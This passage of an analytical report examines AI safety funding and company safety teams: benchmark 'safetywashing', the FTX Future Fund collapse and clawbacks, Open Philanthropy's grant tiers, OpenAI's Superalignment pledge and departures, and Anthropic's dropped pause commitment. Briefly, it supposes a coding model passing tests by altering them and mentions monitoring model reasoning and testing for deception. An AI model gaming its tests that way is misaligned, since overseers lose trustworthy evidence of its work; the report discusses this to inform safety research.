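| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, also used in research on supervision | 77.7% |
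| RMS calibration error | Whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy | 20.1% (with accuracy) |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Higher scores mean safer behaviour throughout, so the negative figures show that more capable models did worse. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and by that standard the first five rows look like more tests of general ability. A company could announce progress on truthfulness after doing nothing more than training a larger model. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias benchmark as a safety result. The benchmark's creators had included that part only for comparison, and its correlation with capability was 76.8%.

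They also describe the charge that "alignment" has come to mean business alignment, or training models to satisfy customers who want code and summaries. But they list this among intuitive arguments that they consider unreliable without measurements, and their own measurements support it only in part. Benchmarks of human preference did correlate with capability, but that correlation doesn't show why a researcher chose a project or what else the work achieved.

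Comparing models can also hide a technique's effect on a single model. The Brier score, which measures the accuracy of probability estimates, correlated 95.5% with general accuracy across the language models. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that it may fairly compare methods of improving calibration on the same model. A researcher who improves a fixed model's honesty isn't safetywashing just because larger models also score better.

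Later work makes the correlations look less stable. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 newer models. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its headline score, which rewards catching unsafe records, had a 76% correlation with a test of general knowledge. The share of harmless records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 16% with that test, down from 85% when the researchers had tested just nine models. More seriously, a program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher headline score than five of the 21 models with usable results.

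*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that a safety test should measure a system's potential for harm, which partly depends on who uses it and how. GPT-5 might count as less safe than GPT-2 because it can help with weapons that GPT-2 lacked the knowledge to design. More capability can prevent accidents while making misuse worse.

The safetywashing charge is strong against companies that advertise rising scores on tests like TruthfulQA, but weak against safety research as a whole. It also suggests that donors should do more good by funding work on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, such as sycophancy in the models Ren and colleagues tested, because companies already have commercial reasons to fix problems that shrink.

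### Five questions on which the views part

1. Is lost money replaced? New money is a poor replacement if it arrives after the teams have broken up, or goes to entirely different work.

2. Do company promises hold? The argument from competition predicts that they fail when a valuable model is ready and a rival is close behind. A promise that a company kept at real cost would count against it. One that has never cost anything is no evidence either way.

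3. Do research priorities survive? If alignment research shrinks while other safety work grows, it matters whether people left a failed method or followed a donor's new interests.

4. Do incidents raise effort? Critics of the companies would look beyond new money and recruits to whether safety staff gain the power to delay a release.

5. Do grant design and norms protect the work? Several donors, longer grants and a habit of helping displaced researchers might carry projects through a crisis. If they don't, the survival of a project may depend mostly on whether one rich person happens to like it.

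## The loss of a major donor in the FTX collapse

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, told journalists that he had gone into finance only to earn money to give away. In February 2022 he became the main donor to a new longtermist funder, the FTX Future Fund. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set a first-year target of at least $100 million in grants and investments, and a ceiling of $1 billion.

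Nick Beckstead led the fund's small team, which wanted projects that could eventually spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The team also wanted to learn how to give money away quickly. According to a June update from the FTX Future Fund (2022), the two main methods it tested were an open call for applications and regranting, which gives chosen individuals a budget to make grants on their own judgement. The open call drew about 1,700 applications.

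By June the fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report (ABI, 2023). By September it had awarded $160 million, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022). Only about a fifth of that went to AI safety. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, Stephen McAleese used grant databases to estimate that the Future Fund gave $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. At that rate it would have given more than $60 million in a year, compared with the roughly $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. Nobody knows whether the pace would have lasted, but researchers had good reason to plan around a second very large donor.

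*Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, written the month after the collapse, repeats a *New York Times* report that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that was a single investment in Anthropic, so the total greatly overstates what safety researchers stood to lose.

### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the Future Fund's team resigned at about the same time. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments.

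Grantees who had never received their money needed another donor or another job, while those who already had it had to decide whether to spend it and risk a clawback. University researchers were in both groups. At least 20 of them had grants of more than $100,000, and ABI describes some who never received the promised funds and others who were trying to repay grants before a court could order them to.

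Grants paid over several years were especially vulnerable. The news organisation ProPublica had a $5 million grant from Bankman-Fried's family foundation, with one payment in 2022 and two more due in 2023 and 2024. The foundation put both later payments on hold, and ProPublica's leaders told staff they would find other money for the work. By contrast, Kahn reports that the trustees of Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, had turned down a Future Fund offer after checking the donor.

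Clawbacks then prolonged the uncertainty for two years. Gifts are natural targets in a bankruptcy because the company received nothing in return that its estate could sell. *FTX Examiner Report*, a post by Molly about the work of Open Philanthropy's legal team, quotes what a court-appointed examiner found in 2024. The estate's lawyers had a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations to all sorts of causes, and they went after the largest first. Without suing anyone, they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits, an average of just under $1.4 million each. They concluded that the smallest grants weren't worth the legal costs, but by then many people with grants of less than $50,000 had received letters demanding repayment.

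Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several similar projects, gave back everything it had received from FTX in 2022, which its *EV updates* puts at $26,786,503. The charity then decided to split its projects into separate legal entities, partly because the affair had shown how a problem at one could threaten them all. Kahn found that the Centre's filings with the British charity regulator had already listed the loss of major donors as a significant risk.

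The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, is the clearest case within AI safety research. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, and in October 2023 the bankruptcy estate asked a court for a subpoena to learn more about the payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). Open Philanthropy gave the centre $4 million in April 2023, and it was still operating in 2025. But new money is less useful to an organisation that may have to reserve some of it for a settlement. A smaller grantee, AI Impacts, received $250,000 from the Future Fund for a survey of AI researchers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $341,000 in 2023, though it might have made that grant even if FTX had not collapsed.

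The deadline for new clawback claims passed in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*, another of Molly's posts, said most recipients should now be safe unless the estate had already filed a complaint against them or they had agreed to extend the deadline. A grantee in New Zealand replied that the limit there was six years, but doubted that anyone would hire local lawyers to recover one person's salary. Another commenter had waited for the deadline and then given an entire grant to global health and poverty charities.

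Anthropic kept the $500 million FTX had invested because it had sold shares in exchange. The FTX estate kept the shares and sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to help repay creditors. FTX's collapse therefore took no money from Anthropic's research budget, but any gain on the shares went to creditors and later investors rather than to a foundation that might have spent some of it on safety research.

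### The pause and the emergency grants

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but its capital had fallen over the previous year, partly because Meta's share price had dropped. The number of requests for longtermist funding had also been growing. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy expected more requests from people the Future Fund had been supporting.

In November 2022 Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar. It kept honouring existing commitments and still made some urgent grants, mostly small ones that seemed very likely to clear any new bar. It also promised money to core grantees where a funding gap would badly disrupt their work. It expected other applicants to wait about a month, and the pause lasted roughly that long.

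Open Philanthropy opened an emergency application form for Future Fund grantees doing longtermist work. People could apply if promised money had never arrived, if they wanted to set aside money they had received so they could return it, or if the collapse had otherwise disrupted their funding. Open Philanthropy judged these applications by its usual standard, while giving some weight to stability and continuity, and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

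One commenter asked whether Open Philanthropy would promise to cover any clawbacks. The promise seemed cheap, since most small grantees would probably never have to repay anything, and it would have let them get on with their work. Open Philanthropy declined. Another commenter pointed out that such a promise can make a lawsuit more likely, because a bankruptcy estate has much more reason to sue a graduate student with no savings if a billionaire's foundation has agreed to pay.

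Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers or find their next position. This sum excludes its grants to affected organisations, which it lists separately.

Some commenters on the pause thought the rescue should be much larger, arguing that extra money would now do an unusual amount of good. Others replied that a Future Fund grant didn't prove that a project was good. One suggested paying three months of exit funding to people whose projects fell below the funding bar, and another suggested asking the former Future Fund team which of its grants it was most enthusiastic about. Asking would have saved time because Beckstead's team had already done a lot of the checking, but the team had picked its grants in a hurry, and Open Philanthropy would still have had to decide how far to trust its judgement.

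### How Open Philanthropy set the new bar

Open Philanthropy set the new bar by ranking past grants, a process Holden Karnofsky described in the January 2023 post *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*. Each team leader ranked nearly all the grants their team had made over the previous 18 months. Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the team leaders, and included some grants by FTX-associated funders. He divided the merged list into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and looked at how much it would cost to fund everything down to each tier. He and his colleagues then agreed, with what he called "a heavy dose of intuition", to fund everything in tier 4 or better, and to fund tier 5 only under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

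As an invented example, suppose a funder spent $20 million over the last 18 months on four of the five grants in the table. The fifth is for a university lab whose donor has just gone bankrupt, and the lab now wants $4 million.

| Rank | Grant | Cost | Good done per $1 million (arbitrary units) | Tier | Decision under the new bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mentoring for new researchers | $3 million | 12 | 2 | Fund |
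| 2 | University lab that lost its donor | $4 million | 9 | 3 | Fund |
| 3 | Team that tests AI models | $5 million | 6 | 4 | Fund |
| 4 | Policy fellowships | $6 million | 4 | 5 | Fund if it takes little time to investigate |
| 5 | Conference series | $6 million | 2 | Below 5 | Reject |

If the funder kept its budget at $20 million, it would pay for the lab by taking $4 million from the conferences, even though they are no worse than before. If it expects more applications as good as the lab's, it has a reason to reject the conferences altogether. Of its original $20 million, $8 million (40%) went to grants that meet the tier 4 bar. Adding the fellowships brings the share to 70%.

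Open Philanthropy's real figures were the same. About 40% of its longtermist grant dollars from the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky's best single estimate was that 55% would have qualified under the new rules. He said the rest weren't bad grants, and he expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise because so many good projects now lacked money. In the invented example, the funder spends $12 million to $18 million under the new bar. Another $6 million of strong applications would raise that to $18 million to $24 million, so a higher bar needn't mean a smaller budget.

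Open Philanthropy sometimes split a grant and ranked the parts separately. Suppose the first $1 million for the conferences pays for a small workshop that does 7 units of good, and the other $5 million pays for bigger venues that do 1 unit per million. The full $6 million still averages 2 units per million, but the workshop, ranked separately, would come third and be funded.

Karnofsky later acknowledged a flaw in the ranking instructions. The instructions were to consider which of two grants Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. This favours large grants, even when they do less good per dollar. For example, a $5 million grant that does 9 units of good per million dollars would rank above a $100,000 grant that does 10 per million, because it does 45 units in total and the smaller grant does only 1. Karnofsky suspected that most of his colleagues had ranked by impact per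 dollar anyway.

Open Philanthropy didn't publish the ranking, although several organisations said they would be happy for their own tiers to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many AI safety projects fell below the new bar, or whether AI did better than biosecurity. Open Philanthropy kept using the tiers after the crisis. Its *Glossary of terms* describes them as the system it uses to rank grants on catastrophic risks, with tier 5 as the lowest it will consider.

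### How fast to spend the money

To decide how many tiers it could afford, Open Philanthropy worked out how much it could spend each year without running out of money too soon. Suppose a funder starts with some capital, earns a real return r on whatever is left, and spends the same real amount every year. To make the capital last T years, it should spend this fraction of its initial capital each year:

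s = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

With a 5% return, the formula gives annual spending of about 8% of the starting capital for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. A funder that starts with $100 million and spends $8 million a year has $97 million left after the first year and $93.85 million after the second. The decline speeds up because there is less capital to earn a return, and the money runs out after about 20 years. Spending $5.5 million a year leaves $99.5 million after the first year, and the money lasts about 50 years. At $5 million a year, the funder spends exactly what it earns, so the money never runs out.

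Karnofsky concluded from this that the choice between 20 and 50 years did not hugely change the annual budget. However, the rule is quite sensitive to a fall in the markets. If the $100 million dropped to $70 million at the start and the funder kept spending $8 million a year, the money would last about 12 years.

He also wrote that spending under the new bar could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in 20 years. That implies spending about 4% of the capital a year, so the capital would still grow if it earned a 5% return. Cook and Corlouer had just recommended that funders together spend at least 5% a year on AI risk. Open Philanthropy arguably had room to replace more of the lost FTX money, but it said it needed to keep money back because good projects would probably multiply faster than its capital over the next few years. It had also cautiously assumed that only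 30% to 50% of its total funding would go to longtermist work.

Karnofsky would have preferred, in theory, to estimate the value of every grant and compare it with the worst grant Open Philanthropy would ever make. He had tried this and seen others try, but never got an answer he trusted enough to overrule his informal judgement. The bar therefore depended partly on the budget and partly on judgement, so it can't be used as an independent measure of how much good research went unfunded after FTX failed.

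### Whether the field shrank

McAleese collected several funding estimates, and Coefficient Giving has since published its own figure for 2024. These figures cover such different things that they don't form a single series.

| Period | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Total spending on AI safety |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2020 | $10 million to $50 million | Spending to reduce AI risk |
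| February to August 2022 | $32 million | The Future Fund alone |
| 2023 | About $80 million | Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund |
| 2024 | $168 million | Commitments by Open Philanthropy alone, including security and fieldbuilding |

AI safety funding was probably tight in 2023. That July, McAleese projected that the main effective altruist funders would give about 30% less to AI safety than in 2022, although the projection may have underestimated Open Philanthropy's giving. By August, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed, said it was unusually short of money. The fund's typical AI safety grant was $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's, so independent researchers and people trying to enter the field may have felt the shortage most.

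The yearly totals can't show how severe the funding shortage was. In 2021 Open Philanthropy committed $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts the full amount in 2021, although equal annual payments would have been $2.2 million. Total funding rose by about $13 million a year on average, so the grant could account for most of a typical year's increase. Counting it all in 2021 would also make funding appear to fall in 2022, even if the Berkeley researchers were still receiving the same amount each year.

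The Future Fund's $32 million figure is also doubtful. McAleese took it from a list of awards, some of which the fund may never have paid. He left out grants made after the start of August because many recipients had to return them. But Effective Ventures returned everything it had received in 2022, including before August, so some of the earlier AI safety money may also have been returned. If 2022 funding was lower than it appears, the fall in 2023 was smaller than it appears too.

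New sources of money appeared between five and thirteen months after the collapse. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce, and later that year OpenAI and a group of large AI companies each announced $10 million for outside safety research. Together these pledges far exceed the Future Fund's AI safety grants, but much of the money was for testing models inside a new public body, and it did little for a university theorist who had needed a salary in December 2022. ChatGPT had also come out less than three weeks after FTX filed for bankruptcy and brought AI far more public attention. The growth that followed, including the much larger increases of 2025 and 2026, is therefore poor evidence that losing the donor did the field little harm, and the field might have grown faster still with FTX's money.

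Staff counts look more reassuring. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), also by McAleese, reports about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 (one full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work for a year) and about 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of roughly 40% a year. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500. About 135 of the 1,100 worked at British, American and European public bodies that didn't exist when FTX failed.

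These counts couldn't have shown a temporary fall. McAleese estimated how many people each organisation had in 2025, then assumed it had been that size every year since its founding. An organisation that shrank from 20 people to 10 after losing its FTX grant, then grew to 30 by 2025, would appear in his model with 30 people throughout. The model also counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, when it was founded. His earlier model started each organisation with one person and added staff at a constant rate, so it wouldn't have shown a temporary fall either.

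Some of the apparent growth also comes from better counting, because the 2025 list includes organisations that the first one missed. A commenter noticed that McAleese's estimate of technical researchers in 2016 had risen from fewer than 50 to more than 100 between the two versions. McAleese agreed that the longer list and the fixed-size assumption could explain this. The estimates for each organisation are rough guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published work.

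The founding dates in his list are more useful, because they don't depend on guesses about staff. Of the technical organisations and research groups he names, 9 date from 2021, 14 from 2022, 10 from 2023 and 15 from 2024. This fits a brief slowdown after FTX, but a drop from 14 to 10 could easily be chance. The list records only three closures, all in 2024, and one is MIRI, which gave up most of its technical work for its own reasons. But a tiny group that started on Future Fund money and closed six months later would probably never have been on the list.

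### What a follow-up of the grantees could settle

Nobody seems to have published a follow-up of all the Future Fund's grantees, though it would answer the question much better than field-wide totals. The work looks manageable because *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants* (2022) points to archived copies of the fund's lists of grants and regrants. The lists may be incomplete, so someone would have to check them against the records of the former team and the bankruptcy court.

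For each AI safety grant, researchers could find out how much the fund promised, how much it paid and how much the recipient returned. They could also find out how long the recipient went without replacement money, who provided it and whether it funded the same project. They would also need to track individual staff, because an organisation may survive but lose its best researchers, or close while its researchers continue their work elsewhere.

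A study of the grantees would need a comparison group, because some people leave AI safety research every year. People with similar grants from other funders in 2022 could serve as that group, if those funders kept paying. Suppose that two years later 90 of every 100 people in that group still worked in the field, but only 75 of every 100 Future Fund grantees did. The collapse would then have caused the field to lose about 15 of every 100 grantees, even if total employment had doubled.

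If most of the 15 left within six months, while waiting to hear about emergency grants, $50,000 each might have kept them. The total, $750,000, is about what Open Philanthropy spent on its career transition grants. If they left later, after finding new funding, money was probably not the main reason.

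## Company safety teams after leadership crises and withdrawn promises

Safety researchers inside an AI company depend on its executives for computing power, though they don't depend on a donor. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team and promised it an unusually large amount of computing power. The team would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, were to lead it.

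The plan needed a lot of computing power. OpenAI expected training on human feedback to stop working once models understood a task better than the people rating their answers. The team therefore wanted to build an automated alignment researcher, a program about as good at alignment research as a person, and run it at large scale to align more capable systems. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people check other AI systems' work. They would then search its behaviour and internal workings for problems, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests detected the misalignment.

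### Three readings of the 20% pledge

OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. The promise could mean 20% each year for four years, 5% each year, or 1% to 2% a year for three years with most of the total in the fourth.

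To see how far these readings differ, suppose OpenAI had secured 10,000 chips by July 2023 and the team had 25 members, roughly its size when it closed. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

| Reading | Chips in the first year | Chips per researcher | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 2,000 | 80 | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% each year | 500 | 20 | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% to 2% for three years, then the rest | 100 to 200 | 4 to 8 | 2,000 chip-years, with 1,400 to 1,700 of them in the last year |

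The team would get 10 to 20 times as many chips in its first year under the 20% reading as under the reading that delays most of the total. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team very little until July 2026 and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

The pledge also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company tripled its chips every year, it would have 270,000 in the fourth year, and the pledged 2,000 would be less than 1% of them. Leike kept this limit on the podcast AXRP, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), where he described the pledge as 20% of the compute "secured so far". 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, left the limit out when introducing its interview with him and mentioned only OpenAI's computational resources. A listener could easily have expected the team's computing power to grow with the company's.

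OpenAI promised the chips for research on aligning superintelligence, not to the Superalignment team specifically. It said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could have counted work done elsewhere in the company. The announcement gave no figure for OpenAI's total computing power and didn't explain whether "secured" included chips on order. It also gave no schedule or rule for deciding which projects counted, so outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI kept the promise.

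### How much the team received

Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20%. Its chips came out of the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between reviews, but senior staff routinely refused the team's requests. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn.

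If the sources are right, OpenAI broke its promise under the 20% reading. It's unclear from their account whether OpenAI also broke it under the 5% reading, because a team with 6% of the chips would still have been nowhere near 20%. The delayed schedule would have been almost impossible to break in the first year. But if OpenAI had meant the delayed schedule, it had an obvious chance to say so in May 2024, when Leike complained publicly that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, responded by thanking him and describing their approach to safety in general terms.

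The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper that tested whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger model, as a stand-in for people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. The researchers trained GPT-4 on a much weaker model's answers, including its mistakes. GPT-4 usually did better than the weaker model, though not as well as when it learned from correct answers. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage of chips held back more ambitious ideas.

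Kahn's sources were all anonymous, which would normally be a reason for caution, but they had good reason to hide their names. OpenAI's exit agreements barred former employees from criticising the company and allowed it to take back shares they had already earned if they did. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Until then, a researcher's silence after leaving was poor evidence that they had been content there.

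### The board crisis and the end of the team

On 17 November 2023, about four months after the pledge, the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board also removed Brockman as its chairman. Sutskever, then a director, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Sutskever publicly regretted his part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and several other directors who had voted against Altman left the board. Sutskever stayed on the payroll for another six months but never returned to work, and Kahn's sources said he did not help direct the team during that time.

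Five of the sources said the team had more trouble getting chips after the crisis. They also thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments about the team's share. If so, OpenAI's public promise depended in practice on one executive's standing in the company.

Another source disagreed, saying the problems had been there from the start. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, said he had been thinking of leaving before the crisis, but that the removal of three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal" (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). OpenAI's quarterly chip budgets could resolve the disagreement. If the team's share fell from 4% in October 2023 to 1% the next spring, the crisis did serious damage. If it was 1% both times, OpenAI was already failing to support the team while Sutskever was still in favour.

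Sutskever and Leike resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI closed the team ten months into its four-year programme. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Leike wrote publicly that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. Sutskever's public message instead expressed confidence that the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike is the better source on the last six months because he was running the team while Sutskever was away.

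### How many people left

In the best-known count of departures, Kokotajlo told Goldman in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Besides Leike and Sutskever, those who had left included Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and John Schulman, a co-founder of the company. Kokotajlo thought they had given up individually rather than left as a group.

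His count is useful but rough, because he had left four months earlier and it isn't clear which jobs he counted as AGI safety. OpenAI defended its safety record in reply but didn't give a number. Kahn had reported in May that at least six safety researchers from several teams had recently left, in addition to Leike and Sutskever. The two counts probably overlap, so adding them would exaggerate the loss.

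OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, and Platformer reported in February 2026 that the company had also disbanded its mission alignment team. OpenAI had created the mission alignment team to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone, so the closure was a smaller loss to alignment research than the team's name suggests. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became the company's "chief futurist".

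OpenAI reassigned the remaining Superalignment staff, as in the two later closures, and let some of them continue similar projects, according to Kokotajlo. They no longer had a leader whose main job was to get computing power for their work.

### Where the researchers went

Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. He said his new team would work on using AI to help supervise AI, on training strong models with weak supervisors, and on automating alignment research. All three had been part of OpenAI's 2023 plan, so he took almost the same research programme to Anthropic.

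Schulman succeeded Leike as scientific leader of OpenAI's alignment work, then left for Anthropic in August 2024. He wanted to concentrate on alignment, but said that lack of support was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to the research. His account is the most direct public challenge to Leike's, though he had been in charge for only about three months. He left Anthropic after about six months and joined Thinking Machines Lab.

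Sutskever co-founded the company Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Its stated aim is close to his old team's, but it is secretive about its research, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of that research is alignment work.

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom it had credited as a contributor to the Superalignment announcement, over an alleged leak. He disputed the charge and said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He later founded an investment fund, so his alignment research seems to have stopped.

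These four are easy to trace because they are well known, and people with fewer job offers may have done worse. Even Leike's move to Anthropic was a loss for OpenAI, because a researcher at Anthropic can publish a method that OpenAI is free to use but can't test it on OpenAI's next model.

Researchers have also moved the other way. The open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* describes the careers of its writers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak worked at Anthropic, Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. At OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments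 that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI was therefore still recruiting experienced safety researchers and giving them important work after the Superalignment team closed. Korbak also helped find out why the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor. Safety research at the company continued after the 2024 departures, but it focused more on monitoring existing systems than on the automated researcher that Sutskever and Leike had planned.

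### The case for spreading safety staff through a company

In 2024, OpenAI told its critics that it had folded the Superalignment researchers into its wider research organisation. Altman and Brockman wanted tight feedback between safety work and the models under development, with more testing and less theory about future systems. Several safety experts told The Information that keeping the team separate may have been a mistake from the start, partly because it encouraged an us-versus-them attitude.

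There is a good practical argument for putting safety researchers on training teams. Suppose a company is training a model to write software, and the model begins to pass tests by altering them. A safety researcher on the training team may notice the same afternoon and change the reward before the behavior becomes established. A separate safety team might not see the model until training is over, when a fix takes weeks and the launch date is set.

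A safety researcher on the training team also reports to someone who has to meet the launch date. Suppose a company spreads 25 safety researchers across five product teams, and in the three months before each launch their managers have them spend half their time on ordinary debugging. With two launches a year, the company loses a quarter of its safety work, equivalent to just over six full-time researchers. The loss could go unnoticed because the staff list still shows 25 people, whereas the leader of a separate safety team would at least notice it.

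The Information also raised the concern that the 2024 reorganisation seemed to put more power directly under Altman. OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee to advise the board, but its members were four of the board's eight directors, including Altman, the chief executive. With him as a member, the committee couldn't give the board an independent view of his decisions.

OpenAI's spending on safety may well have grown since then. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports a figure that the company disclosed in August 2026, when it had also paused some of its training. The figure happens to match the 2023 pledge, but it covers monitoring of the company's own models, not research into controlling much smarter ones. If the 20% is a proportion of the work being monitored, a company could use a sixth of its computing power (20 of every 120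 units) for monitoring and almost none for new alignment research.

### The October 2026 firings

Spreading safety staff through a company works only if they can raise problems and, where necessary, discuss them with outside experts. That freedom was at the centre of the dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni. OpenAI suspected a leak about the internal design of its models. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, says security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

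According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI publicly repeated its position that the three researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information. OpenAI also told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

Korbak and Balesni say their jobs involved talking to outsiders. Korbak was OpenAI's contact with METR, and Balesni was trying to arrange an agreement between companies not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang, by contrast, was told by OpenAI that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access, and that when she opened a sensitive message by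 accident, she reported it within minutes.

Outsiders would need to see the policies and the messages to settle these claims. If OpenAI is right, it enforced ordinary rules on staff who happened to work on safety, but if the researchers are right, employees can lose their jobs for conduct that was normal the month before. Either way, the rules were less clear to the people doing the work than they should have been. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside organisations, which would weaken safety work even if OpenAI replaced all three researchers immediately. The company could test his claim by publishing how many concerns staff raised in the months before and after they left.

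### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has had no comparable leadership crisis, but it has withdrawn a more important promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous ones. Anthropic promised to pause development of larger models, or delay their release, whenever it became able to build them before it could take the precautions their level required.

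The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed that commitment. As Semafor reported, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular reports about the risks of the company's models.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason and added that a careful company that stops alone can no longer do safety research on the most advanced systems. This is a serious argument, especially for a company whose founders wanted to influence the field by staying at the front of it.

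The change matters only when Anthropic's safeguards are inadequate and a rival is close behind. The old policy required a pause in that case, and the new one doesn't. If the safeguards are good enough, neither policy calls for a pause, and if they are inadequate but Anthropic is far ahead, it can still be expected to wait. A pause is most likely to be needed in a close race, because companies then have the least time to build safeguards.

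The new condition is also hard to check. Anthropic might, for example, be three months ahead in writing software and two months behind in mathematics, and its rivals keep their best models secret before release. The company must judge for itself whether it has a significant lead, when a pause could cost it billions of dollars. The old policy also relied on Anthropic's judgement, since the company decided whether its own safeguards were adequate, but outsiders at least knew what should happen if they weren't.

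Anthropic did better than OpenAI in one respect, because it changed a published policy on a known date, and anyone can compare the two versions and criticise the difference. OpenAI never announced that it was abandoning the 20% pledge, and outsiders learned of the problem from people who feared losing their shares. Researchers deciding where to work will find an openly changed policy much more useful than a promise the company quietly ignores.

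In October 2026, according to the *Journal* report, Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, "employee-like access", including office space and internal tools. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR, except in categories the company considers especially likely to leak, such as the design of its models. This gives outsiders a better view of the risks, but it doesn't restore the promise to stop if the risks are too high.

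### Disclosures that would settle the question

Three kinds of figures would show whether safety work at a company had held up after a crisis or a broken promise.

| Subject | What the company should publish each quarter | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Full-time equivalents on safety research, with arrivals, departures and time spent on other work | Whether people who changed teams kept doing the research |
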